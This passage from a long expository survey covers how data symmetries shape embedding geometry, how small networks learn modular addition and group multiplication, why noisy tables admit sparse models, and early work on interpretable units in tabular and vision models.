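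log(Pᵢⱼ ÷ PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words occur close together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The result is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often.

For months, this number depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February occur together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, since moving both months by the same amount changes nothing. The inner products must then depend only on the gap between the months, and the mathematics of such patterns gives sines and cosines. If m numbers the months from 0 to 11, the two largest coordinates are proportional to

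cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

which places the months at 30-degree intervals around a circle. Smaller coordinates go around two or more times a year and add ripples. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, which do not repeat, and map-like patterns for places. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings and in large language models, although their proofs cover only the embeddings.

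Deleting all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia counts removed the most obvious source of the circle. The months still formed a circle in the right order in the embeddings (leaving out May, which has other meanings), because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The deletion changed only 144 of about 625 million entries in the table of counts. A part that survives a change to the data may therefore still come from the data, because one hidden variable can affect the counts for thousands of words.

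The circle is also dense in the same way as the belief states. Most months have a nonzero value on both axes, whichever two axes you choose, even though the time of year is easy to name.

Other symmetries lead to other shapes. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved a version of the result for any *group* of symmetries, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. One example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. How often two chords occur together changes little when both move up by the same interval, or when both are inverted, which turns major chords into minor ones and the reverse. These symmetries account for 82% of the variation in the chord counts. They imply that the major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, ordered by the circle of fifths in the main pair of dimensions. The same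 arrangement appeared in a small transformer trained on chords, although the researchers fitted the sizes of the predicted circles to the model's activations.

Storan and colleagues' other new example is the night sky. Earlier work had found that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. The theory also predicts finer wave patterns over the sphere if how often two stars are mentioned together depends only on the angle between them. The researchers found these patterns in five of seven models. The link to text is weaker than for the months. Word counts from four astronomy books showed a weaker version of the sphere, but the researchers had picked these books from 24 because their counts followed positions in the sky. A general sample of Wikipedia, about 130 times as long as the four books together, showed no relation between word counts and positions in the sky.

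The theory applies only to families of words whose counts have at least an approximate symmetry. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their counts have one, and they expect that many other families do not.

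## Do networks trained on the same algorithmic task learn the same structure?

For some tasks, researchers can write down the full rule. They can then train networks on the same task in different ways and compare each network's parts with the rule. The most studied such task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 11 + 3 = 2 modulo 12.

### Addition on a circle

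Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. The network memorised these first and learned to solve the rest much later. The researchers then worked out its method. In their description, p is the modulus, k is a whole number called the frequency, and w = 2πk/p.

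1. The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does this for several frequencies, and each frequency arranges the numbers around its circle in a different order.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
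4. The scores from all the circles add up, and the highest total wins.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. Their cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, where 2 is. The candidates then score as follows:

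| Candidate answer | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on a circle, any single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015, so a network needs several frequencies to give the correct answer a large lead.

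Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. For 433 of its 512 MLP units, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The network can therefore be decomposed by frequency, and this description is faithful as far as these tests show. The description is sparse only in that it uses few frequencies, because every number has a position on all five of the corresponding circles.

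The training procedure also mattered. Without weight decay or another regulariser, the networks only memorised. Even with the same settings, chance can decide the outcome in very small networks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that changing the order in which the computer adds up numbers can determine whether a run generalises, although it does not detectably change the average success rate.

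### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and found another, which they called the Pizza. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and another had fixed attention that gave every position equal weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

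The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two points, as in the identities above. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then doubles its angle. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the average is (−0.14, −0.17), at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling this gives 462.9 degrees, which is equivalent to 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

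ReLU units can approximately double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this test leaves the MLP itself unexplained, and argues that the MLP's units together carry out numerical integration, approximating an integral by a sum.

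Averaging has a drawback. The points for 3 and 6 are far apart, so their average is only 0.22 from the centre, while the average of 4 and 5, which have the same sum, is 0.90 from it. In the Pizza, this distance multiplies every candidate's score:

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour dial, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the average doesn't distinguish their sums, 12 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave only 33% accuracy, while three gave 91%.

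Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms with two measurements. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza, whose scores depend heavily on that difference. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the two inputs' embeddings affect the output in the same way. It is close to 1 for the Pizza, because an average treats both inputs alike.

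| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |

They then trained many networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. Networks with little ordinary attention tended to learn the Pizza, while those with more tended to learn the Clock, and the change from one to the other was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. All of these networks learned the same sums, so the task did not determine how they combined the two numbers.

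The task may not even determine that networks use circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that circles appear consistently across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic structure in a very different kind of network. But only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their test for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have had nearly circular embeddings, but some had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

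### Shuffling five cards

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the question to other *groups*, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network is given two shuffles and has to predict the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

They proposed an algorithm based on *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The simplest useful representation of a shuffle is its sign, which is 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Combining two odd shuffles gives an even one, just as (−1)(−1) = 1. The sign rules out half the candidates, and a representation with 4 × 4 matrices can distinguish all 120. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and picks the candidate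 whose matrix best matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, one set for each frequency, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But across 50 runs on the five-card task, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The sign and one of the 4 × 4 representations were the most common. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against *strong universality*, in which they share the same features and circuits.

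Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and disagreed about the algorithm. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. In their account, each unit tests a simple fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether the ace ends up on top. (The set of shuffles that put the ace on top is an example of a *coset*.)

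Suppose the five places in the deck have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The unit takes the value of the place the second shuffle draws its top card from, and subtracts the value of the place the first shuffle moves the ace to. The total is zero only if these are the same place, which means the ace ends up on top. If the first shuffle moves the ace to place 2 and the second draws its top card from place 4, the total is −2 − 2 = −4, so some other card is on top. A ReLU turns negative totals into zero, which would look like a match, so the network needs another unit that computes the opposite total. There are 25 combinations of card and final place, and testing all of them identifies the combined shuffle.

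Most units in Stander and colleagues' 228 networks fitted this kind of pattern almost exactly. Replacing every ReLU with an absolute value, which removes the need for the extra unit, lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. Stander and colleagues also argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted either account, and said they could not replicate the rest.

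Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had correctly described individual units but not how the units work together. They proposed a combined account and tested whether a program could use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, as a complete explanation should allow. Using the coset account, the program could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of 100 new networks. Using the combined account, it guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time that trying every pair took, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. A poor guarantee can result from a crude proof as well as from a wrong explanation, but many of the networks that failed the test did differ from the combined account.

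Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism as described, and got results in the same direction. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct. The researchers knew the rule, could test every input and had only one hidden layer to explain, so this is a warning for work on larger models, which usually lacks these advantages.

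The combined account also helps explain which parts recur. Two of the representations use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one of them far more often. Wu and colleagues calculate that a minimal circuit needs 25 units for the more common one and 100 for the other. The group determines these sizes, so the task affects how likely networks are to learn each part, though chance affects which parts a particular network learns.

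### A more general description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the different accounts describe variants of a single algorithm. It starts from the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which splits one modular sum into smaller ones. To add 8 and 12 modulo 15, we can add them modulo 3 to get 2 and modulo 5 to get 0. The only number from 0 to 14 that fits both results is 5.

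This exact method does not work for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, because it has no smaller factors. In McCracken and colleagues' account, the network uses an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on its circle, which they call an *approximate coset*. The numbers are arranged differently on each circle, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

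They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If m is the number of frequencies, chosen at random, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ when

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of p = 113, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times as large needs only two more. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

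The architecture can greatly change how many frequencies a network learns. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which is nearly all the frequencies available. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. The task is the same, so the small number of frequencies is partly a result of the architecture. McCracken and colleagues do not know why this happens. The task also has some influence on which frequencies a network learns, since networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

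Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They studied hundreds of networks and treated all the units with the same frequency as one group. Before the ReLU, most units compute

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are offsets that differ from unit to unit. If φ and φ′ are equal within each unit, the group represents only the sum of the two points, which fills a disc, as in the Pizza. If they are unrelated, the group represents both positions separately, and the activations form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). The researchers found the disc in networks with fixed attention and in those with ordinary attention, including a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. The torus appeared when the network had no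 attention and received the two embeddings side by side.

The two kinds of transformer still differed significantly on average in Zhong and colleagues' measurements, although the measurements did not always separate them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few units in the networks with ordinary attention contained a term that depends directly on a + b, which suggests some multiplication. They consider the disc and the torus versions of the same structure, because flattening the torus in a particular way produces the disc. By that standard, nearly all the networks share a structure, but the flattening discards information in the torus.

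Whether these networks learn the same structure therefore depends on how detailed the description is. They seem to share the general method of combining several imprecise clues, but not the particular frequencies or the way they combine the inputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests a different standard, under which two networks have the same features if rotating one network's directions makes them match the other's. The copying and rotated cat-and-car layers would then count as equivalent. A general description can help researchers recognise what a new network is doing, but to edit that network, they still have to find its particular parts.

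### Addition inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) found that three of them represent numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a direction that tracks the number's size. Circles alone would not be enough because ordinary sums don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add using a version of the Clock. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) instead described a "bag of heuristics", in which many MLP units each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raise the scores of the answers that fit.

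The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Suppose some units indicate that 27 + 46 is between 68 and 77, and others indicate that it ends in 3, which together leave only 73. Responding to a final digit amounts to responding to one of ten positions on a circle, so a unit that looks like a heuristic on its own could be part of a circular representation spread across many units. Both accounts also resemble the approximate remainder method, because they describe narrowing several possible answers to one by combining partial information. They differ on whether the model has a general procedure for addition or only a large collection of special cases that together cover most sums.

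Feucht and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for a general procedure. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), they found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model uses this mechanism rather than moving around the circular representation of months that language models learn. The mechanism consists of several parallel computations that together identify the answer, although each is ambiguous on its own.

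A small network trained only to add modulo 12 would have no decimal arithmetic to reuse. The solution to a task can therefore depend on what else the network has learned, which experiments on a single task cannot show. We also have less evidence about how consistent these mechanisms are across language models than across small networks. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) notes that researchers have not systematically measured how similar the circuits of separately trained models are, so we don't yet know whether weak or strong universality holds for language models.

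## Are real tables sparse, or do they only permit sparse models?

Researchers can write down the whole rule for modular addition, but nobody can do that for a bank's table of loan applicants, in which each row is a person and each column is a variable, such as the number of recent credit enquiries. Still, statisticians have often found that short models, which use only a few columns, predict outcomes in such tables about as well as large neural networks do. This may be because the process behind the table has input sparsity, or because the table is too noisy for anyone to tell a sparse process from a dense one.

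### Many models with nearly the same error

Leo Breiman, a statistician, noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Take a class of models, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data and f̂ the model with the lowest error. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class with

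L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

where θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong about 27% of the rows and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong about 28% or fewer.

Semenova and colleagues argued that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. Suppose every model in the class has a simple model within a distance δ, as when a shallow decision tree approximates a deeper one. If the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of radius δ (every model within δ of some central model), then the simple model nearest the centre lies inside the ball and is therefore nearly as accurate as the best model. If the set contains ten non-overlapping balls, it contains at least ten simple models. In their experiments, most learning methods performed similarly on data sets with large Rashomon sets.

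*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO released a table with 23 columns on people's credit histories for a competition to explain black-box models that predict who will default on a loan. The organisers thought no interpretable model would be accurate.

| Model | Accuracy on new people |
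|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| One decision tree with 7 leaves | about 72% |
| Sparse additive model with 11 features | 72.3% |

The first five figures are averages over ten splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so most of the differences mean little. The last two models are both small enough to print on a page, but the additive model adds up a score for each feature, with no interactions between features, while the tree depends on interactions.

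The models also rely on different columns. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling an outside estimate of the person's risk raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees but by only 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss by 23% for logistic regression and not at all for the additive risk model. Correlated columns can probably substitute for one another here. A short list of columns from one accurate model is therefore poor evidence about which variables caused the defaults.

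### Why noise makes room for simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise in the outcomes helps explain why so many tables have simple, accurate models. For example, two people with identical credit records can have different outcomes if one loses a job.

Part of the reason is that random errors in the recorded outcomes make differences between models smaller and harder to measure. Suppose that one model is wrong about 5% of people and another about 10%, and that 20% of the recorded outcomes then flip at random. The error rates rise to 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. With 1,000 test rows, the standard error of the first model's error rate also grows from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

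Semenova and colleagues describe a longer path from noise to simple models:

1. Noise in the outcomes increases the variance of the loss.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between a model's performance on the training data and on new data.
3. The analyst notices this gap in validation tests and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best one.

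They proved that random flips increase the variance and found the pattern in the last step on 19 data sets. Part of the effect comes from the analyst's choice of model class, because a class with fewer bad models has a larger fraction of good ones. But even when the class stayed the same, noise tended to make the models in the Rashomon set disagree more in their predictions.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that analysts generally don't have to trade accuracy for simplicity if there is enough noise and simple functions approximate complex ones well. Rudin came to this view partly through predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from very noisy records, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

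This argument does not require the process behind the data to be sparse. Suppose that an outcome depends on 51 independent variables. One accounts for 20% of the variation, the other 50 account for 0.1% each, and the remaining 75% is noise. With 500 rows of data, a model that uses only the strong variable leaves about 80% of the variation in new data unexplained. Ordinary regression on all 51 leaves about 83%, because estimating the small effects adds more error than including them removes. The sparse model therefore predicts better, even though all 51 variables affect the outcome. With 5,000 rows, the sparse model still leaves about 80% unexplained, but the full regression leaves only about 76%.

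If many models fit the data equally well, nobody can tell from the fit which one matches the process that produced the data. Rudin does not claim that a simple model reveals this process, and recommends other methods for questions about causes.

Rudin contrasts noisy tables with image and language problems, where large neural networks dominate. A picture of a chair always has the label "chair", so the label isn't random. The contrast fits image classification better than language modelling. Many different words can follow the same sentence, so predicting the next word is noisy in Rudin's sense, yet large networks do it far better than small models. Noise alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a small model will be accurate enough.

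### The illusion of sparsity

An analyst can also guard against noise by keeping every variable and shrinking the estimated coefficients towards zero. In the example with 500 rows, multiplying the 50 small coefficients by 0.4 leaves about 78% of the variation unexplained, less than the sparse model leaves.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built a method that allows for both dropping and shrinking, to find out which one economic data favour. They used a linear model in which each coefficient βᵢ is

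- zero, with probability 1 − q
- a draw from a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ²γ², with probability q

Here σ² is the noise variance. A low q means a sparse model, and a low γ² means strong shrinkage. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior (a probability distribution over the unknown quantities) and updates that distribution with the data. Under this prior, every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

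They applied the method to six well-known data sets, two each from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. The subjects included economic growth across countries, stock returns and court rulings on government seizures of private property. Only one data set, on crime rates in US states, clearly favoured a low q. In the other five, models with more than a handful of predictors were more probable, usually with strong shrinkage. The data provided little evidence about which predictors to include, and Giannone and colleagues call the habit of ignoring this uncertainty an "illusion of sparsity". Their model also predicted new data better than sparse models in all six data sets.

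They tested the method on artificial data with 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. It recovered roughly the right share of relevant predictors, except when the predictors explained very little of the outcome, where it was biased towards sparsity. The lasso, a standard method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, greatly overestimated the sparsity when all 100 predictors mattered. The penalty in an ordinary SAE has the same form.

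In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) responded to an earlier version of the paper, arguing that its result depends on the prior. They reanalysed five of the six data sets and found three problems.

- **Tiny coefficients.** The method often included predictors whose coefficients were close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive. In one of the finance data sets, two such predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%. Counting them as included makes the model look denser than it is in practice.
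- **Random predictors.** Fava and Lopes added two columns of random numbers to each data set. The method included them only 2 to 4% of the time in the crime data and 12 to 21% of the time in two others, but it did poorly at excluding them elsewhere.
- **The bell curve.** When they replaced it with a distribution that makes large coefficients more likely, the method selected fewer predictors.

The reply weakens the case that the five data sets are dense, but it doesn't show that they are sparse. Fava and Lopes could not identify a distinct pattern of sparsity in them either, and neither version of the method did very well in their simulations. With a few hundred rows, a coefficient of zero and a very small one predict almost the same data, so the answer depends heavily on the prior.

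### Few causes behind many columns

Sparsity also depends on which variables the table records. Giannone and colleagues point out that if only the first principal component of the predictors matters, the model is sparse in the principal components and dense in the original columns. The rotated cat-and-car layer is an example of the same problem in a network.

*Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (Liao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a few hidden causes can lead to dense models of the recorded variables. Suppose one hidden factor, such as the state of the economy, drives the outcome, and each of p recorded variables equals that factor plus its own independent noise, with the same variance as the factor. The best linear forecast then gives every variable the same coefficient, 1/(p + 1). With 100 variables, the model has 100 nonzero coefficients of about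 0.01, even though there is only one hidden cause.

Their theorem assumes that the recorded variables help only because they reflect the hidden factors. If the outcome depended directly on one recorded variable, the model could be sparse. Under the theorem's assumption, even an analyst who knew which columns were irrelevant could get worse forecasts by removing them. Irrelevant columns can stabilise a regression that has about as many predictors as rows. In a data set on economic growth across countries, adding columns of random numbers cut the mean squared error of an unpenalised regression from 20.24 to about 1.

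Researchers have much stronger evidence of dense structure in human genetics. In 1918 R. A. Fisher showed that many genes with small effects could together produce continuous variation in a trait such as height, as *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts. By comparing the genomes of large numbers of people, researchers have since found that the variants most strongly associated with a typical trait account for only a small part of its inherited variation, and tens of thousands of others account for most of it. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that this can hold even for a relatively simple trait, the level of urate in the blood. Boyle, Li and Pritchard estimate that about 100,000 variants affect height, a figure cited in *Genomic and transcriptomic analyses reveal polygenic architecture for ecologically important traits*.

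Boyle, Li and Pritchard explained this with the *omnigenic model*. A small number of core genes act directly on the trait. Nearly every other gene active in the relevant tissue belongs to the same regulatory networks as the core genes, so it affects them at least slightly. These peripheral genes are so numerous that their tiny effects add up to most of the inherited variation. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* calls the model well supported. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* found evidence for several of its main assumptions but did not estimate effect sizes.

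The model is sparse in core genes but dense in variants. Simon's near-decomposability therefore needs caution, because weak links that are each safe to ignore can together matter more than the strong ones.

### Sparse tables and attention between columns

With neural networks for tables, researchers can vary the sparsity of the data and the architecture separately. A *tabular foundation model* is a transformer trained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table with some outcomes missing, it predicts them without further training. The distribution of its training tables acts as its prior.

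In *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) first tested released models by adding useless columns to 42 real data sets, up to seven for every original column. The share of variation explained fell by a median of 0.071 in TabDPT, which turns each row into a single token. It fell by only 0.001 in TabPFN v2, which keeps the cells of a row in separate tokens and alternates between attention across rows and across columns.

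These models also differ in their training data, so the researchers trained small networks of both kinds on identical artificial tables. The outcome was a weighted sum of k of the d columns plus noise, and k varied from one column to all of them. For such tables the ideal estimate of each column's coefficient is known exactly:

estimate for column j = λ · qⱼ · cⱼ

where cⱼ is the average product of the column and the outcome, qⱼ is the probability that the column matters, and λ shrinks every estimate by the same factor. If all columns matter, every qⱼ is 1. If only some do, the network has to work out qⱼ from the whole table. For example, take 50 rows and two columns with c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 0.3, and the same noise as in the experiment. If both columns matter, the estimates are 0.73 and 0.28. If only one does, they are 0.76 and 0.001.

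With one relevant column out of ten, the row-based network's squared error exceeded the ideal predictor's by 0.34, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Errors in the estimated coefficients accounted for 98% of that difference. With one relevant column out of 20, the difference was 0.63. It almost disappeared when every column mattered.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the signals that one column sent to the others by 10%. When the column was relevant, this mainly changed that column's own coefficient, especially in the last layer, in both the small network and TabPFN v2. The computation can therefore be partly separated by column. Sparse data made this separation useful, but only one of the two architectures could use it well. The controlled tests covered linear rules and uncorrelated columns, and do not show where the network determines a column's relevance.

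### Structure that the training tables lacked

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave seven networks of this general kind data points from sine waves and tested whether a linear map could read the wave's frequency from the activations. It could in all seven, including one trained only on tables generated by decision trees. The outcomes in those tables change in steps and were generated without waves. Over five training runs of that network, the linear map explained 95% of the variation in frequency, compared with 9% for the same networks with random weights.

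The network also used this information. In a larger version with 192 dimensions, the researchers replaced the values along the 16 directions most related to frequency with the values for a different wave. This removed 68% of the squared difference between the network's original prediction and its prediction for the other wave. Doing the same with 16 random directions removed 6%.

The random baseline lacked this pattern, so training must have organised the activations this way, but it did not copy the generative structure of the training tables. Sharma and colleagues suggest that any network that predicts from examples has to estimate how quickly the outcome changes with the input, because that determines how far away an example can be and still be informative. If so, the structure comes from the task of prediction, which all these networks share.

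Real tables have no true frequency to look for, so experiments on them could show only that the given examples affect predictions mainly through a limited part of the activations. In seven of eight pairs of data sets, 64 of TabPFN's 192 directions accounted for 85 to 95% of the effect of replacing all of them. This structure is low-dimensional, but nobody has identified what the directions represent.

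### Do tables lead to less modular networks?

Real tables usually have correlated columns, which might make it harder for a network to keep its parts separate. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few hidden variables and then reconstruct it. The study trained five types of autoencoder on four real tables and on dSprites, a set of simple artificial images, with three random starts for each combination, or 75 runs in total.

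They divided each table's columns into groups, such as education and employment, and measured modularity on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means each hidden variable responds to only one group, and 0 means it responds equally to all groups. The average was 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for images. The abstract describes modularity as about 50% lower on tables, but the average for tables is about 26% lower. One type of model, the β-VAE, scored higher on tables than on images.

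The claim in the paper's subtitle, that image-domain interpretability "fails" on tabular data, is stronger than the evidence. Both averages are close to zero. When Roy and colleagues assigned the inputs to groups at random, the average over all the networks fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so most of the score depends little on whether the groups are meaningful. One of their circuit methods, which measures how much of an effect passes through each layer, was uninformative on both images and tables, because every signal in these networks must pass through every layer.

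The clearest difference was in the β-VAE, which compresses more strongly than an ordinary autoencoder. On a table of people's incomes, changing its hidden variables had about 1/260 of the effect on the output that it had in an ordinary autoencoder. But the β-VAE reconstructed that table very badly, so it had mostly failed to learn. Roy and colleagues attribute the lower modularity on tables to correlated columns. This is plausible, but testing it would require images with correlated factors or tables with independent ones. dSprites can't provide such images because its factors are independent by design.

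### Looking for units that people can name

Two studies searched TabPFN for single units that respond to medical diagnoses. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) found that most units did not respond strongly or selectively to any diagnosis code, though a few did.

 

*ConceptTracer* (2026) found that less than 1% of units were significantly responsive and selective. One of these, in a late layer, responded to diseases of the circulatory system as a whole, and another, in the first layer, responded to disorders of the body's fluid and salt balance. These few units are interpretable in a limited sense, but most of TabPFN's computation has no such label. Examining single units may also miss interpretable structure. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) trained probes on the activations and found signs of the intermediate steps of multi-step arithmetic.

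Designers can also build nameable parts into a network. In *XNNTab*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) put an SAE inside a network for tables so that its predictions depend on sparse features, then assign concepts to those features. The network was about as accurate as networks without this constraint. The Rashomon argument gives a reason to expect this on noisy tables. If many networks predict about equally well, designers can often choose one with parts that people can name, even if the process behind the table has no such parts.

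## Do vision models hold sparse, nameable parts?

Nobody knows all the hidden variables behind a photograph or a bank's table of loan applicants. But people can outline a dog or a brick wall in a photograph, so researchers can compare a unit's activity with these labelled regions.

### Edges from photographs

Some of the best evidence that natural images have sparse structure came from neuroscience. Many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to an edge at one place and one angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the statistics of images could explain this. They took small patches from photographs of natural scenes and learned a dictionary that rebuilt each patch as a weighted sum of entries. Their loss, like an SAE's, combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Most entries became small edge detectors, each with its own position, angle and scale,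 much like the cells. The training used no labels and no task beyond describing the patches.

As with an SAE, the loss rewards sparsity, so the sparsity of the code is weak evidence about images. The learned edge detectors are better evidence, because the loss does not specify edges. Photographs consist largely of smooth surfaces with abrupt boundaries, so most edge detectors are inactive on any one patch.

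The statistics of images also affect networks that learn to classify them. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* measured how strongly the layers of these networks respond to small changes in orientation. Like people, the networks were most sensitive near the vertical and the horizontal, the most common orientations in natural scenes. This result is about how finely a network represents angles, though, and neither study shows whether a classifier has separate units for things like dogs.

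### Rotating the units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a way to count such units.

1. They collected images in which people had labelled regions with about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes.
2. For each unit, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%.
3. They scored the unit on each concept by dividing the overlap between the marked and labelled areas by their combined area.
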